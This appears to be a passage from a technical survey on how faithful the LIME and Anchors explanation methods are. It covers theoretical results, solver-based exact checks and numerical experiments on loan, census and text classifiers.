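Reducing LIME's bandwidth to make it more local can make the explanation useless rather than more faithful. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found this in *S-LIME* when they explained the predictions of a random forest trained on wine data. At a bandwidth of 0.1, every weight was zero. Increasing the bandwidth from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

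This happens because LIME draws its copies before it applies the bandwidth. A smaller bandwidth reduces the copies' influence but doesn't move them closer to x. With a bandwidth of 0.1, a copy at a distance of 1 counts e^−100 times as much as x itself, or about 4 × 10^−44. As the bandwidth shrinks, soon only copies practically identical to x have any influence. These copies fix the surrogate's output at x but contain no information about what happens when a feature changes.

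In the loan example, the weights approached 1, 0 and 0 as the kernel shrank, rather than all approaching zero. That calculation used every pattern and no penalty. The LIME package uses a ridge penalty of fixed size, so as the copies lose influence, the penalty eventually outweighs them and pushes all the weights to zero.

Gaudel and colleagues' alternative, s-LIME, draws the copies at a distance that matches the bandwidth. If the model is smooth at x, s-LIME's weights approach the gradient as the bandwidth shrinks. But a random forest's output is a series of flat steps, with a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so s-LIME also returns zeros when the bandwidth is small enough. s-LIME doesn't work on text because it needs to change features by small amounts, and a word is either present or absent.

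This problem mostly affects people who narrow the bandwidth themselves, since the default for tables is wide. Still, an explanation of a random forest has to cover a region large enough to include some of the steps in the forest's predictions, and how large is a matter of judgement.

### What an exhaustive search for anchors would guarantee

Anchors is harder to analyse than LIME because its result depends on a long search with random samples. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, studied an idealised version for text that examines every possible set of words in a document. Among the sets with a precision of at least 0.95, it selects the shortest, and if several are equally short, the most precise of them. To make a copy of the document, it replaces each word outside the set by "UNK" with a probability of one half.

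A word the model ignores provably never appears in the anchor that this search returns. Adding such a word makes a rule longer without making it more precise, so the same rule without the word is always a better option.

The default software doesn't have this guarantee. Suppose a model labels a review positive if it contains at least one of five words, and a review contains all five, once each. A copy loses all five one time in 32, so every one-word rule passes the threshold, including "the", which has a precision of 0.969. The exhaustive search would pick one of the five words that matter, since each has a precision of 1. The official code skips the final comparison of precision, so it can return "the". Comparing estimated precisions wouldn't fully solve the problem. If the search tested "the" on ten copies, all ten would stay positive 73% of the time, and "the" would then appear as precise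 as the five words that matter.

Even the idealised search can leave out a word that the model requires. Lopardo and colleagues consider a model that labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor contains both words. If "very" occurs five times, the anchor contains only "good". The chance that a copy loses all five occurrences is 1 in 32, so "good" alone has a precision of 0.969, which is above the required threshold. With four occurrences the chance is 1 in 16, and the precision of "good" alone is too low. The official code gave nearly the same results over 100 runs. A reader who sees only "good" would wrongly expect a positive label for any review that contains it.

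For linear classifiers, the theory predicts that anchors contain only words that push towards the prediction, and that the search adds them in order of each word's coefficient times its rarity in the collection of documents. Lopardo and colleagues compared this prediction with the official code's anchors, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. The score was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, but only 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDB. For reviews that the model classified with less than 75% confidence, the scores were 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. The scores for all reviews were lower because many anchors qualify when a prediction is easy, and the official code chooses among them at random.

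The "UNK" replacement matches the software's default, but the other assumptions are more restrictive. The theorems apply to models that use only how often each word occurs and how rare it is, which excludes language models that use word order. The result for linear classifiers also relies on an approximation whose proven error bound is at least 7.15/√d for a document with d distinct words. This bound can be below 0.05 only if the document has more than 20,000 distinct words. The approximation was much more accurate than this in experiments.

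### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, proposed two measures that apply to rules, weights and several other kinds of explanation. Let x′ be a random input from the population on which people use the model. Then:

consistency at x = P( f(x′) = f(x) given that x′ gets the same explanation as x )

sufficiency at x = P( f(x′) = f(x) given that the explanation of x also applies to x′ )

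One example uses US census records and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model predicted that one man didn't. His anchor had three conditions: at most a high-school education, no capital gains, and a census sampling weight below a certain value. In the test data, 1,690 people satisfied these conditions, and 1,655 of them got the same prediction as he did, so the sufficiency was 98%. Anchors gave this exact rule for only 53 people. All 53 got the same prediction, so the consistency was 100%.

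An anchor applies to everyone who satisfies its conditions, so its sufficiency is the share of those people who get the same prediction as x. Precision is defined the same way, except that Anchors estimates it on altered copies from the perturbation distribution D, while sufficiency refers to the inputs the model receives in use. The two agree only if the copies resemble those inputs. In the loan example, the rule "high income" had a precision of 0.75 on one set of copies and 0.96 on another.

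Sufficiency often has no definite value for LIME, because the weights don't come with a region in which they apply. Consistency does have a definite value, but Dasgupta and colleagues point out that it isn't perfect. In the earlier example, where a $10,000 debt limit falls inside a bin from $8,000 to $12,000, two applicants who share all their other bins but owe $9,000 and $11,000 get the same weights and opposite decisions. SHAP, the related method, avoids this because its weights always add up to the model's output minus a constant, so inputs with identical weights must have identical outputs.

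Both measures can be estimated from a sample of inputs with their predictions and explanations, as long as the explanations repeat. If a system uses 100 different rules equally often, about 500 inputs are enough to estimate its average consistency with a typical error below 0.09. If every input gets a different explanation, no sample is large enough. Dasgupta and colleagues constructed two explanation systems whose outputs are identical on any finite sample, although consistency and sufficiency are both 1 for one system and both 0.5 for the other. LIME's weights are decimal numbers with some sampling noise, so they rarely repeat exactly. Measuring their consistency requires rounding them first, and the result depends on the rounding.

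### From a good fit to a reliable explanation

LIME chooses its weights for fidelity. Readers usually want something closer to precision. They want to know whether another case that looks the same as theirs according to the explanation will get the same decision. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) proved that fidelity can guarantee precision, provided that the surrogate is exactly right at x.

Koriche and colleagues code every feature as +1 or −1 and scale the model's output to lie between −1 and 1, or to be exactly −1 or 1 for a classifier. An explanation is a list of weights w, at most k of them non-zero, and the surrogate's output for a copy z is w·z, the sum of each weight times the feature's value. The weights must satisfy w·x = f(x), which means the surrogate must match the model f exactly on the input x being explained. They call this requirement anchoring, but it is unrelated to the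 Anchors method. For a borrower offered an interest rate of 8%, for example, the explanation might be that low debt subtracts 3 points and a short credit history adds 11, for a total of exactly 8.

They then define two errors:

relevance error: R(w) = E[ ¼ (f(z) − f(x))² given w·z = w·x ]

fidelity error: F(w) = E[ ¼ (w·z − f(z))² ]

E is the average over random copies z. For a classifier, the relevance error is the share of copies that get a different decision from x, among those that the explanation does not distinguish from x. If every feature used pushes the output for x in the same direction, the undistinguished copies are those that match x on all of those features, and the relevance error is one minus the precision of the corresponding rule.

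Each feature of a copy independently keeps its value from x with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ). Here a larger σ means a smaller neighbourhood, the reverse of LIME's bandwidth. At σ = 0 each feature is a coin flip, and at σ = 1 it keeps its value 73% of the time. The theorem is that, for any σ of 0 or more,

R(w) ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k × F(w)

With two features, σ = 1 and a fidelity error of 0.02, the factor is 1.368² = 1.87, so the relevance error is at most about 0.037. This means that at most about 3.7% of the copies that match x on the explanation's features can get a different decision.

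In the proof, the surrogate's output on those copies is w·x, which equals f(x), so comparing the model with f(x) is the same as comparing it with the surrogate. The total error on these copies can't exceed the total error on all copies. These copies also aren't too rare, because they include every copy that keeps both features, and a copy keeps both with a probability of at least 0.73² = 0.53. Dividing 0.02 by 0.53 gives about 0.037.

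A small fidelity error guarantees a small relevance error, but the converse does not hold. The earlier loan model approves applicants with a high income and either low debt or a long history. Suppose a surrogate gives income and debt a weight of ½ each and history none. The model approves every copy with a high income and low debt, so the relevance error is zero. But when a copy has only one of the two, the surrogate's output is 0 and the model's is 1 or −1. The fidelity error is 0.098, from which the theorem guarantees only that the relevance error is at most about 0.184. Choosing weights for their fidelity can therefore miss an explanation that has no relevance error.

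The theorem doesn't cover LIME because LIME doesn't require the surrogate to equal the model at x. With the package's defaults, the surrogate gave the loan applicant 0.82 when the model gave 1. The first step of the proof then fails, since a copy can agree with the surrogate and still differ from f(x). A weaker bound still holds, equal to twice the original bound plus half the squared gap at x. With a fidelity error of 0.02 and a gap as large as the loan applicant's, the bound rises from 3.7% to about 14%. LIME's default copies for tables weaken the guarantee further because they are much less local. In a table with ten columns, a copy keeps a given feature only about 27% of the time, even after the proximity weighting, so for two features the factor would be about 14 instead of 1.87.

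The other assumptions are easier to meet. The theorem needs no knowledge of the model's internals, and anyone who can query the model can estimate the fidelity error. It does assume that the +1s and −1s determine the model's output, which isn't true of a table with binned numbers unless the software always replaces a bin with the same value. A larger σ tightens the guarantee but limits it to copies closer to the input. With five features, the factor falls from 4.8 at σ = 1 to 1.3 at σ = 3, but at σ = 3, a copy of an input with 30 features differs from it in only one or two of them on average.

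### Why nobody can promise the best explanation

Koriche and colleagues also proved that finding the best explanation of this kind is extremely hard. Deciding whether a neural network's prediction has an explanation with at most k features and a relevance error below a given level is NP^PP-hard, which means that it combines a search over many candidates with a count over many inputs for each one. With 30 binary features and k = 5, there are 142,506 sets of five features to consider, and each leaves more than 33 million ways to fill in the other 25.

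Results like this are about exact answers in the worst case. They mean that no practical method is likely to find the best explanation of every large network and prove it is the best. Typical models may still be easier to explain, and Anchors can still estimate a particular rule's precision by sampling.

Koriche and colleagues cite proofs of a similar barrier for rules. Even for decision trees, it is NP-hard to find a sufficiently precise rule that is close to the shortest possible. Anchors doesn't guarantee that its rules are close to the shortest, so if it returns five conditions, a rule with two might have been just as precise. Koriche and colleagues' own methods minimise the fidelity error under the anchoring requirement, with a guarantee, and had a lower relevance error than LIME in their benchmarks.

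### What an outsider can check

A bank's customers can't query its model at will, and the bank may have reasons to make its explanations look good. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how much customers could establish by pooling the decisions and explanations they received.

In this analysis, an explanation is a region around an input x together with a simple classifier for that region. For an anchor, the region is all inputs that satisfy the rule, and the classifier gives them all the same prediction. An explanation counts as bad if its classifier disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of the inputs in the region. The auditor wants to know what share of the explanations is bad.

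To check a region, the auditor needs other customers who fall inside it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases required grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. They also gave an auditing procedure whose required number of cases grows at about the same rate, so the size of the regions is the main obstacle. If an anchor covers 8% of applicants, a pool of 1,000 contains about 80 to test it on. If it covers one in 2,048, like the eleven-condition rule in the previous section, the pool will probably contain nobody it covers except the person who received it.

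The region an explanation covers can shrink very quickly as the number of features grows. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation that covers a ball around it is either wrong on at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than a billionth of the population.

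The lower bound describes the worst case, in that any auditing procedure will fail on some model and set of explanations. An honest bank with a simple model may be easier to check. The bound's other conditions are mild. At least one feature must vary continuously, as income does, and the regions must be very small. It is less clear how well the bound applies to LIME, which doesn't specify a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that anchors on tables with few columns can be audited, and that explanations of images mostly can't.

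An auditor who can query the model largely avoids this obstacle, because they can generate as many inputs inside a region as they need, however rare those inputs are in the population. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore conclude that auditors need more access than customers have.

### How much a true explanation can rule out

A reader can learn very little about a model from a true explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start from the set of all models that the reader considers possible. The prediction for an input x rules out some of them, and the explanation rules out more. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models are, as a group, less able to fit random labels on a sample of inputs, an ability measured by Rademacher complexity.

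By this standard, anchors are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. If a rule has 96% precision, a tree of unlimited depth can put each of a thousand given applicants in a separate tiny box, label them in any way, and still give the rule's prediction to 96% of everyone who satisfies it. The rule therefore doesn't narrow down how the model treats those thousand people. A shallow tree can't make so many exceptions, so the rule is informative if the reader knows the tree is shallow.

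Günther and colleagues prove the same for gradients. If the model can be any differentiable function, its gradient at x places no useful limit on its output anywhere else, because the slope at x can change without changing the model's values at any other point in a sample. The gradient becomes informative when there are limits on how steep and how curved the model can be. They count LIME as a gradient-based method. But their proofs use the exact gradient, while LIME's default weights are averages over a wide neighbourhood, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the LIME package.

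Their conclusion that local explanations provide no tangible information about complex models seems too strong for anchors. If a rule really has a precision of 96% on the population, a new applicant who satisfies it has a 96% chance of the same prediction, however complicated the model is. Their measure doesn't capture this because it lets the model vary after the sample has been fixed, so the exceptions can always fall on the people in the sample. The result is more worrying for someone who wants to know about one particular case, since the rule can't show whether that case is among the 4% of exceptions.

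Most models that people explain with LIME and Anchors, such as large forests and neural networks, have no stated limit on their complexity. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such limits, for example on how sharply the output can change, or vouch for an explanation across a neighbourhood instead of at a single point.

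## What exact checks with logic solvers found

Anchors estimates a rule's precision from a sample, so it can miss exceptions. Someone with access to the model's internals can search for exceptions exhaustively by translating the model into logic and running a solver on it, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist. Researchers did this for LIME and Anchors in 2019 and found that most of the explanations had exceptions. How much that matters depends on what an explanation should guarantee.

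### From trees to constraints

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) studies boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. Its simplest example classifies animals using seven trees, one for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Each tree checks a single feature of the animal. The mammal tree gives a score of 0.3615 if the animal produces milk and −0.0537 if it doesn't, while the bird tree gives 0.2853 if the animal has feathers and −0.0547 if it doesn't.

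The translation turns each yes-or-no question into a logical variable and each tree's score into a numerical variable. A numerical column gets one logical variable for every threshold that the trees test. Every path through a tree becomes a constraint, such as "if milk is true, the mammal tree scores 0.3615". Further constraints add up the scores for each class.

To check an explanation, the solver adds the requirements that the explanation's features keep their values and that some other class scores at least as high as the predicted one. If no input can meet all the requirements, every input with those feature values gets the same prediction. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample, which is an input that meets them all.

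For a bear, "gives milk" passes the check on its own, because no other class can score as high as 0.3615. For a pit viper, Anchors returned the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. None of the seven trees use hair or teeth. A correct explanation needs six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

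### Three verdicts

Ignatiev and colleagues sorted explanations into three groups:

- An optimistic explanation has a counterexample.
- A pessimistic explanation has no counterexample, but it would still have none after losing at least one of its features.
- A realistic explanation has no counterexample and no superfluous features.

The lender approves people with a high income and either low debt or a long history. For the applicant with all three, the explanation "high income and low debt" is realistic. Adding "long history" makes it pessimistic, and "high income" alone is optimistic.

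The study used larger models than the one in the animal example. Each had 50 trees per class and up to three questions on each path. The study covered five data sets: incomes from the US census (adult), Lending Club loans (lending), people released from North Carolina prisons (recidivism), criminal defendants (compas) and German borrowers (german).

| Data set | Inputs | Anchors: optimistic | pessimistic | realistic | LIME: optimistic | pessimistic | realistic |
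|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% |
| lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| compas | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% |
| german | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% |

The lending results look so different because a few conditions are enough to guarantee that model's prediction. When Ignatiev and colleagues used the solver to correct Anchors' rules for the lending data, the average length rose only from 1.3 conditions to 1.4. On the german data, which has 21 features, it rose from 2.2 to 9.0. Even the shortest correct explanations there averaged 6.3 conditions, so most of Anchors' rules were far too short to guarantee the prediction.

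This test suits Anchors better than LIME. LIME's weights estimate how much each feature moves the output, but they don't imply that the listed features determine the prediction. The user also has to set how many features LIME lists. Ignatiev and colleagues set this number to the length of a correct explanation that the solver had already found, then checked the listed features as if they formed a rule.

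That choice of length helped LIME, because its lists were longer than Anchors' rules on most of the data sets, and a longer list leaves fewer features free to vary. On the lending data, where the lengths were nearly equal, LIME's explanations were optimistic eight times as often as Anchors'. LIME's lower share of optimistic explanations on the other four data sets is therefore poor evidence that it is more faithful.

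### What an anchor promises

Ribeiro and colleagues promised only that a rule's precision would very probably reach 95% on copies drawn from D. A rule with a precision of 0.96 meets that standard but still counts as optimistic, because it has exceptions. One exception is enough, even for a rule that leaves ten features free, each with four possible values, and so covers more than a million combinations.

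*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) defends the stricter test. It quotes the Anchors paper's statement that changes to the other features "do not matter", and argues that if this is true of a rule, the rule should pass the solver's check. But the Anchors paper's next sentence says that the prediction is "(almost) always" the same, and its formal definition states the threshold. The criticism therefore fits the paper's informal wording better than its method. Still, a borrower who reads "if high income, then approved" may well take it as a guarantee.

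Requiring certainty can also make explanations too long to be useful. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, point out that one feature may determine the model's output in 99% of cases even when the only certain explanation lists every feature. Suppose a model approves everyone with a high income, except people who differ from one approved applicant in exactly one of 19 other yes-or-no features. If all combinations are equally likely, "high income" has a precision of 0.99996 for that applicant, but a certain explanation has to fix all 20 features.

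### Leaving out impossible inputs

A second objection is that the solver may find counterexamples that could never occur, such as an unmarried husband. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) repeated the check, excluding such inputs. They searched each data set for patterns without exceptions, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married", and restricted the solver to inputs that fit them. For LIME, they kept only the features whose weights favoured the prediction.

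The table gives the average share of explanations without a counterexample, over 62 versions of 24 data sets.

| Model | Anchors, all inputs | Anchors, patterns respected | LIME, all inputs | LIME, patterns respected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 24.0% | 73.9% | 6.1% | 31.1% |
| Boosted trees | 13.9% | 73.0% | 38.3% | 60.6% |
| Binarised neural networks | 6.6% | 70.1% | 8.2% | 47.9% |

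Most of the anchors that failed the original check failed only on inputs that break some pattern in the data. More than a quarter of anchors still have a counterexample that fits all the patterns.

The true share may be higher, because a pattern without exceptions in the training data can still have exceptions elsewhere. On held-out data, the average pattern was about 99% accurate, and each data set had around 2,000 patterns. If 1% of new cases break each of 2,000 patterns, the average new case breaks 20 of them. The solver was therefore probably ignoring some real people, which makes the explanations look better than they are.

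### Counting the exceptions

Model counting measures how common counterexamples are, because it counts the inputs that satisfy a formula instead of looking for just one. Dividing one such count by another gives a rule's precision without sampling inputs.

In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) applied model counting to small binarised neural networks, whose weights and neuron outputs are all +1 or −1. The network for the Adult dataset, with about 25 neurons per layer, became a formula with 50,000 variables and 202,000 clauses. Exact counting was too slow even at this size, so they used an approximate counter, whose error in practice is typically around 4%.

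Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99 for 300 inputs from each data set. The precision found by counting was lower by 0.34 on average for adult, 0.25 for recidivism and 0.13 for lending, which puts it at roughly 0.65, 0.74 and 0.86. Narodytska and colleagues then counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule. The gaps shrank to 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08, but the average precision was still below 0.95 on all three data sets.

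These exceptions are clearly not rare. But the count weights every combination of features equally, while Anchors fills in its copies from real rows. As the loan example showed, a rule's precision can change a lot with the distribution, even without any estimation error. A gap of 0.34 could therefore come partly or wholly from the choice of D.

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) partly separated the two in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*. Precision is easy to calculate exactly for a single decision tree, because every input follows exactly one path. In their worked example, 16 possible inputs satisfy a rule, and the tree gives 15 of them the same prediction as x, the input being explained, so the rule's precision is 0.9375.

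They ran Anchors twice on up to 500 inputs from each of seven data sets, with its usual precision threshold of 95%. The first run used the training data, and the second used data in which all combinations of feature values were equally likely, which is the distribution that the exact calculation assumes. They also tested their own method, which reads the tree and drops features one at a time as long as the exact precision stays at 95% or more.

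| Data set | Anchors' precision, training data | Anchors' precision, uniform data | Anchors' conditions, uniform data | Conditions in Izza and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes (adult) | 76.8% | 93.7% | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| Skin diseases | 32.9% | 87.2% | 13.1 | 4.1 |
| Chess endgames | 69.4% | 97.3% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Letters | 71.3% | 66.3% | 13.7 | 8.0 |
| Soybean diseases | 33.6% | 75.0% | 19.2 | 6.4 |
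| Spam | 63.3% | 65.3% | 28.0 | 3.8 |
| Textures | 32.2% | 31.6% | 17.5 | 5.4 |

The defense of Anchors holds for the first three data sets, where matching the distributions removes most of the shortfall in precision. It holds only partly for soybean diseases, where precision more than doubles but stays 20 points below the threshold, and it fails for letters, spam and textures. On the texture data, rules that should hold at least 95% of the time held less than a third of the time, even though they had more than 17 conditions. Izza and colleagues note that Anchors' software can generate copies from outside the distribution of the data it receives, which may be part of the reason. Their own method needed far fewer conditions on six of the seven data sets, so precision didn't require long rules.

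These checks don't measure how precise an anchor is on the inputs a model receives in use. An anchor that often fails when every combination of feature values counts equally can still hold for most actual people, as the census rule did for 98% of those it covered.

### Neural networks and realistic inputs

Solvers handle decision trees, decision lists, random forests and boosted trees well, but Marques-Silva acknowledges that neural networks are still a problem. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) made some progress by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network returns a range that is certain to contain the original's output, so an explanation sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the check on the smaller network is inconclusive, the method splits some of the merged neurons and retries.

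This cut the time for a certified explanation by 36% to 56%, but one still took about two minutes for a handwritten digit, 20 minutes for a small photograph and almost three hours for a traffic sign. Anchors took about a second or less. The certified explanations are also hard to read, because they averaged 204 pixels with a limit of 100 seconds per digit.

Bassan and colleagues also checked Anchors on 100 images from each data set, letting pixels outside the explanation change only within a set distance of the original image. Anchors' explanations were sufficient for 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the photographs. The distance limit excludes far-fetched inputs, but a single exception still makes an explanation insufficient. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can change a neural network's output, and random sampling would almost never find them.

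Restricting the checks to realistic inputs is harder than scaling them up. A solver can enforce a rule about husbands, but Narodytska and colleagues point out that for some kinds of data, such as images, there may be no logical formula that separates valid inputs from invalid ones.

### From certainty to probability

Researchers who use formal methods have increasingly adopted a standard like the one Anchors uses. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that critics found the demand for certainty too strict, and defines a probabilistic version in which the prediction only has to stay the same with at least a chosen probability under a distribution D. Setting that probability at 0.95 gives Anchors' threshold for precision. Unlike Anchors, formal methods try to prove that an explanation meets the threshold. Izza and colleagues do this for trees, and the 2026 bound for anchored linear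 explanations provides such a proof when the fidelity error is small.

Blanc and colleagues showed that such a proof doesn't always require access to the model's internals. Their algorithm only queries the model. It computes the path that x would follow through a huge decision tree that imitates the model, without building the rest of the tree, and uses the features on that path as the explanation. For most inputs, the explanation provably has the required precision, and its length depends on how many features the model's predictions need on average, not on how many features the data has. By contrast, they found that for some models where two features are enough on average, Anchors' greedy search returns rules that use a large share of all the features.

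The proof assumes yes-or-no features with all combinations equally likely, and it allows the algorithm to fail on a small share of inputs. A borrower can't tell whether their application is one of those inputs, although the algorithm tests each explanation with further queries and returns nothing if the test fails.

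## What numerical experiments show about fidelity

Numerical experiments test fidelity by running the model on a sample of inputs, which can be real data, and comparing its outputs with the explanation. Unlike solvers, they don't need access to the model's internals, and they can be used on large models, most of which solvers can't handle. But the comparison can be scored in several ways, and these can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

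### Scores that disagree

Four kinds of score are common:

- Local R² measures the surrogate's fit on altered copies.
- Accuracy in a ball is how well the surrogate matches the model's classes within a set distance of x.
- Precision on test data is a rule's precision on real inputs instead of altered copies.
- Stability is how similar the explanations are when the method runs again on the same input.

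Which of two surrogates has the higher R² can depend on how the score weights the patterns. This happens with the lender's model that approves a high income with either low debt or a long history. When all eight patterns count equally, the surrogate fitted with equal weights has an R² of 0.73 and the one fitted with the halving kernel has 0.71. When nearer patterns count more, the same two surrogates score 0.80 and 0.82, so their order reverses.

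Someone who reads any output above 0.5 as an approval gets seven of the eight patterns right with the halving surrogate. The anchor "high income and low debt" covers only two patterns and gets both right, so it has higher precision (100% versus 88%) but gives fewer correct predictions.

LIME is more stable than Anchors here, because it will list the same three features every time, while different runs of Anchors may return either of two tied rules. Delaunay (2023), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, describes two indices for repeated runs of linear explanations, one measuring whether the same features recur and the other whether their weights stay similar. A high score on either is not evidence that an explanation is true, since a method that gave every applicant the same features and weights would score perfectly on both.

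Papers use "fidelity" in different senses, so two papers that report it may have measured different things. Delaunay uses "adherence" for agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the model's, and reserves "fidelity" for whether an explanation names the features the model uses.

### Worse near the input than far from it

LIME's weights should describe the model near x. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) tested whether they do in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. They trained a random forest to tell apart two interlocking crescents in an artificial data set of 1,000 points, then ran LIME on three of its predictions. Here, LIME's surrogate amounts to a straight line with one class on each side.

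The forest's boundary bends, so it runs in different directions near the three points. But LIME's three lines had similar slopes and roughly followed the overall divide between the crescents. Laugel and colleagues then sampled points uniformly from balls of different sizes around each input. The surrogates matched the forest clearly worse in small balls than in large ones, although a local explanation should match better close to the input.

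Three points in a toy data set are weak evidence, but the likely cause applies to other data sets too. LIME samples the whole range of the data, so features that matter everywhere can hide features that matter only around x.

Laugel and colleagues proposed a fix called Local Surrogate. It searches outwards from x for the closest point with a different prediction, samples evenly from a ball around that point, and fits a linear model there. They compared it with LIME on the crescents and on four real data sets. The scores below are averages, measured in a small ball around x. A score of 1 means the surrogate ranks every point of one class above every point of the other, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

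| Data | LIME, default kernel | LIME, narrower kernel | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Popularity of news articles | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrowing the kernel made little difference on the real data, even though Laugel and colleagues chose the width that worked best for each data set. Individual scores also varied a lot around the averages. LIME's scores for credit card customers had a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.21, so a fair number of those explanations were probably little better than guesses.

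However, the score requires both classes to be present in the ball, and a customer whom the model considers very safe may have only other safe customers nearby. For that customer, Local Surrogate describes a part of the boundary that may be far away. This helps someone who wants to know what would change the decision, but is less useful for learning how the model treats similar people. The method also doesn't limit how many features receive a weight, so for a table with many columns the list would need trimming to be readable, which could lower the fit.

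### Simulated readers

In the 2018 Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested explanations in a way closer to how readers use them, by applying them to other cases. They simulated readers who follow fixed instructions. For each of the datasets on census incomes, released prisoners and Lending Club loans, they trained three models: a logistic regression, an ensemble of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network. The explanations came from one part of the data, and the simulated readers used them to predict the model's output for real people in another part.

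A reader with an anchor makes a prediction only for people who satisfy its conditions. How a reader would use LIME's weights is less obvious, so Ribeiro and colleagues simulated two kinds of reader. The naive reader applies the weights to everyone. The cautious reader applies them only when the surrogate's probability for the predicted class is above a threshold, which the researchers tuned until this reader was as precise as the reader with anchors.

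| Data and model | Precision: anchor | Precision: LIME, naive | Coverage: anchor | Coverage: LIME, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Incomes, boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Incomes, neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Prisoners, logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Prisoners, boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
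| Prisoners, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

Anchors are 15 to 28 percentage points more precise than LIME when a naive reader uses it, but they apply to far fewer cases. For 100 people from the income data and the logistic regression, a reader with an anchor gets about ten right and at most one wrong, and makes no prediction for the other 89. The naive reader with LIME gets 81 right and 19 wrong. For the prisoner data and the neural network, an anchor applies to only about one person in 90, so its high precision is of little use to anyone who wants to understand the model more widely.

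The cautious reader is a fairer comparison because the precision is equal. LIME covers more people in five of the nine cases, and anchors in four. So LIME's weights seem to carry about as much usable information as the rules do, but they come with no indication of when to use them. The right threshold ranged from 67% to 91%, and Ribeiro and colleagues could find it only by looking at the test answers, which a real reader can't do. They also tried restricting the LIME reader to people who resemble x, but this worked worse than the threshold.

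Narodytska and colleagues counted every combination of feature values equally and found that anchors had a precision of roughly 0.65 to 0.86 on the same three data sets. In the figures above, which come from data on real people, precision was 0.93 or higher. The models were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many of the exceptions to the anchors' rules are combinations that rarely occur.

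A reader can make up for low coverage by looking at several anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues picked them one at a time, each time choosing the rule that added the most people not yet covered. For the boosted trees on the prisoner data, one anchor covers 4.8% of people on average. Ten chosen this way cover about half, but the reader then has ten rules to remember.

### Why experiments on text favour weights

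*Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) concludes that feature-based explanations have higher fidelity than rule-based ones. Most of the apparent conflict with the opposite conclusion above comes from what the paper measured.

One study explained a linear model that classifies film reviews by adding up one weight per word. It computed fidelity, the share of reviews on which an explanation and the model agree, only for global surrogates, which imitate the whole model at once. A logistic regression scored 0.99 to 1.00 and a decision tree 0.76 to 0.88. But a logistic regression also adds up one weight per word, so it was nearly the same kind of model as the one it imitated. The decision tree would presumably have scored higher than the logistic regression if the model being explained had also been a tree.

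Cesarini and colleagues tested LIME and Anchors with measures on different scales, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. For LIME, they changed sets of words and checked whether the model's output moved in proportion to the sum of those words' weights. The correlation was 0.91 to 0.94 when the model used 100 words or more. With only ten words it was −0.02, but random weights scored −0.82, so the test is probably too noisy to be informative with so few words. For Anchors, they measured the share of reviews that the rules predicted correctly, which was 0.54 to 0.65.

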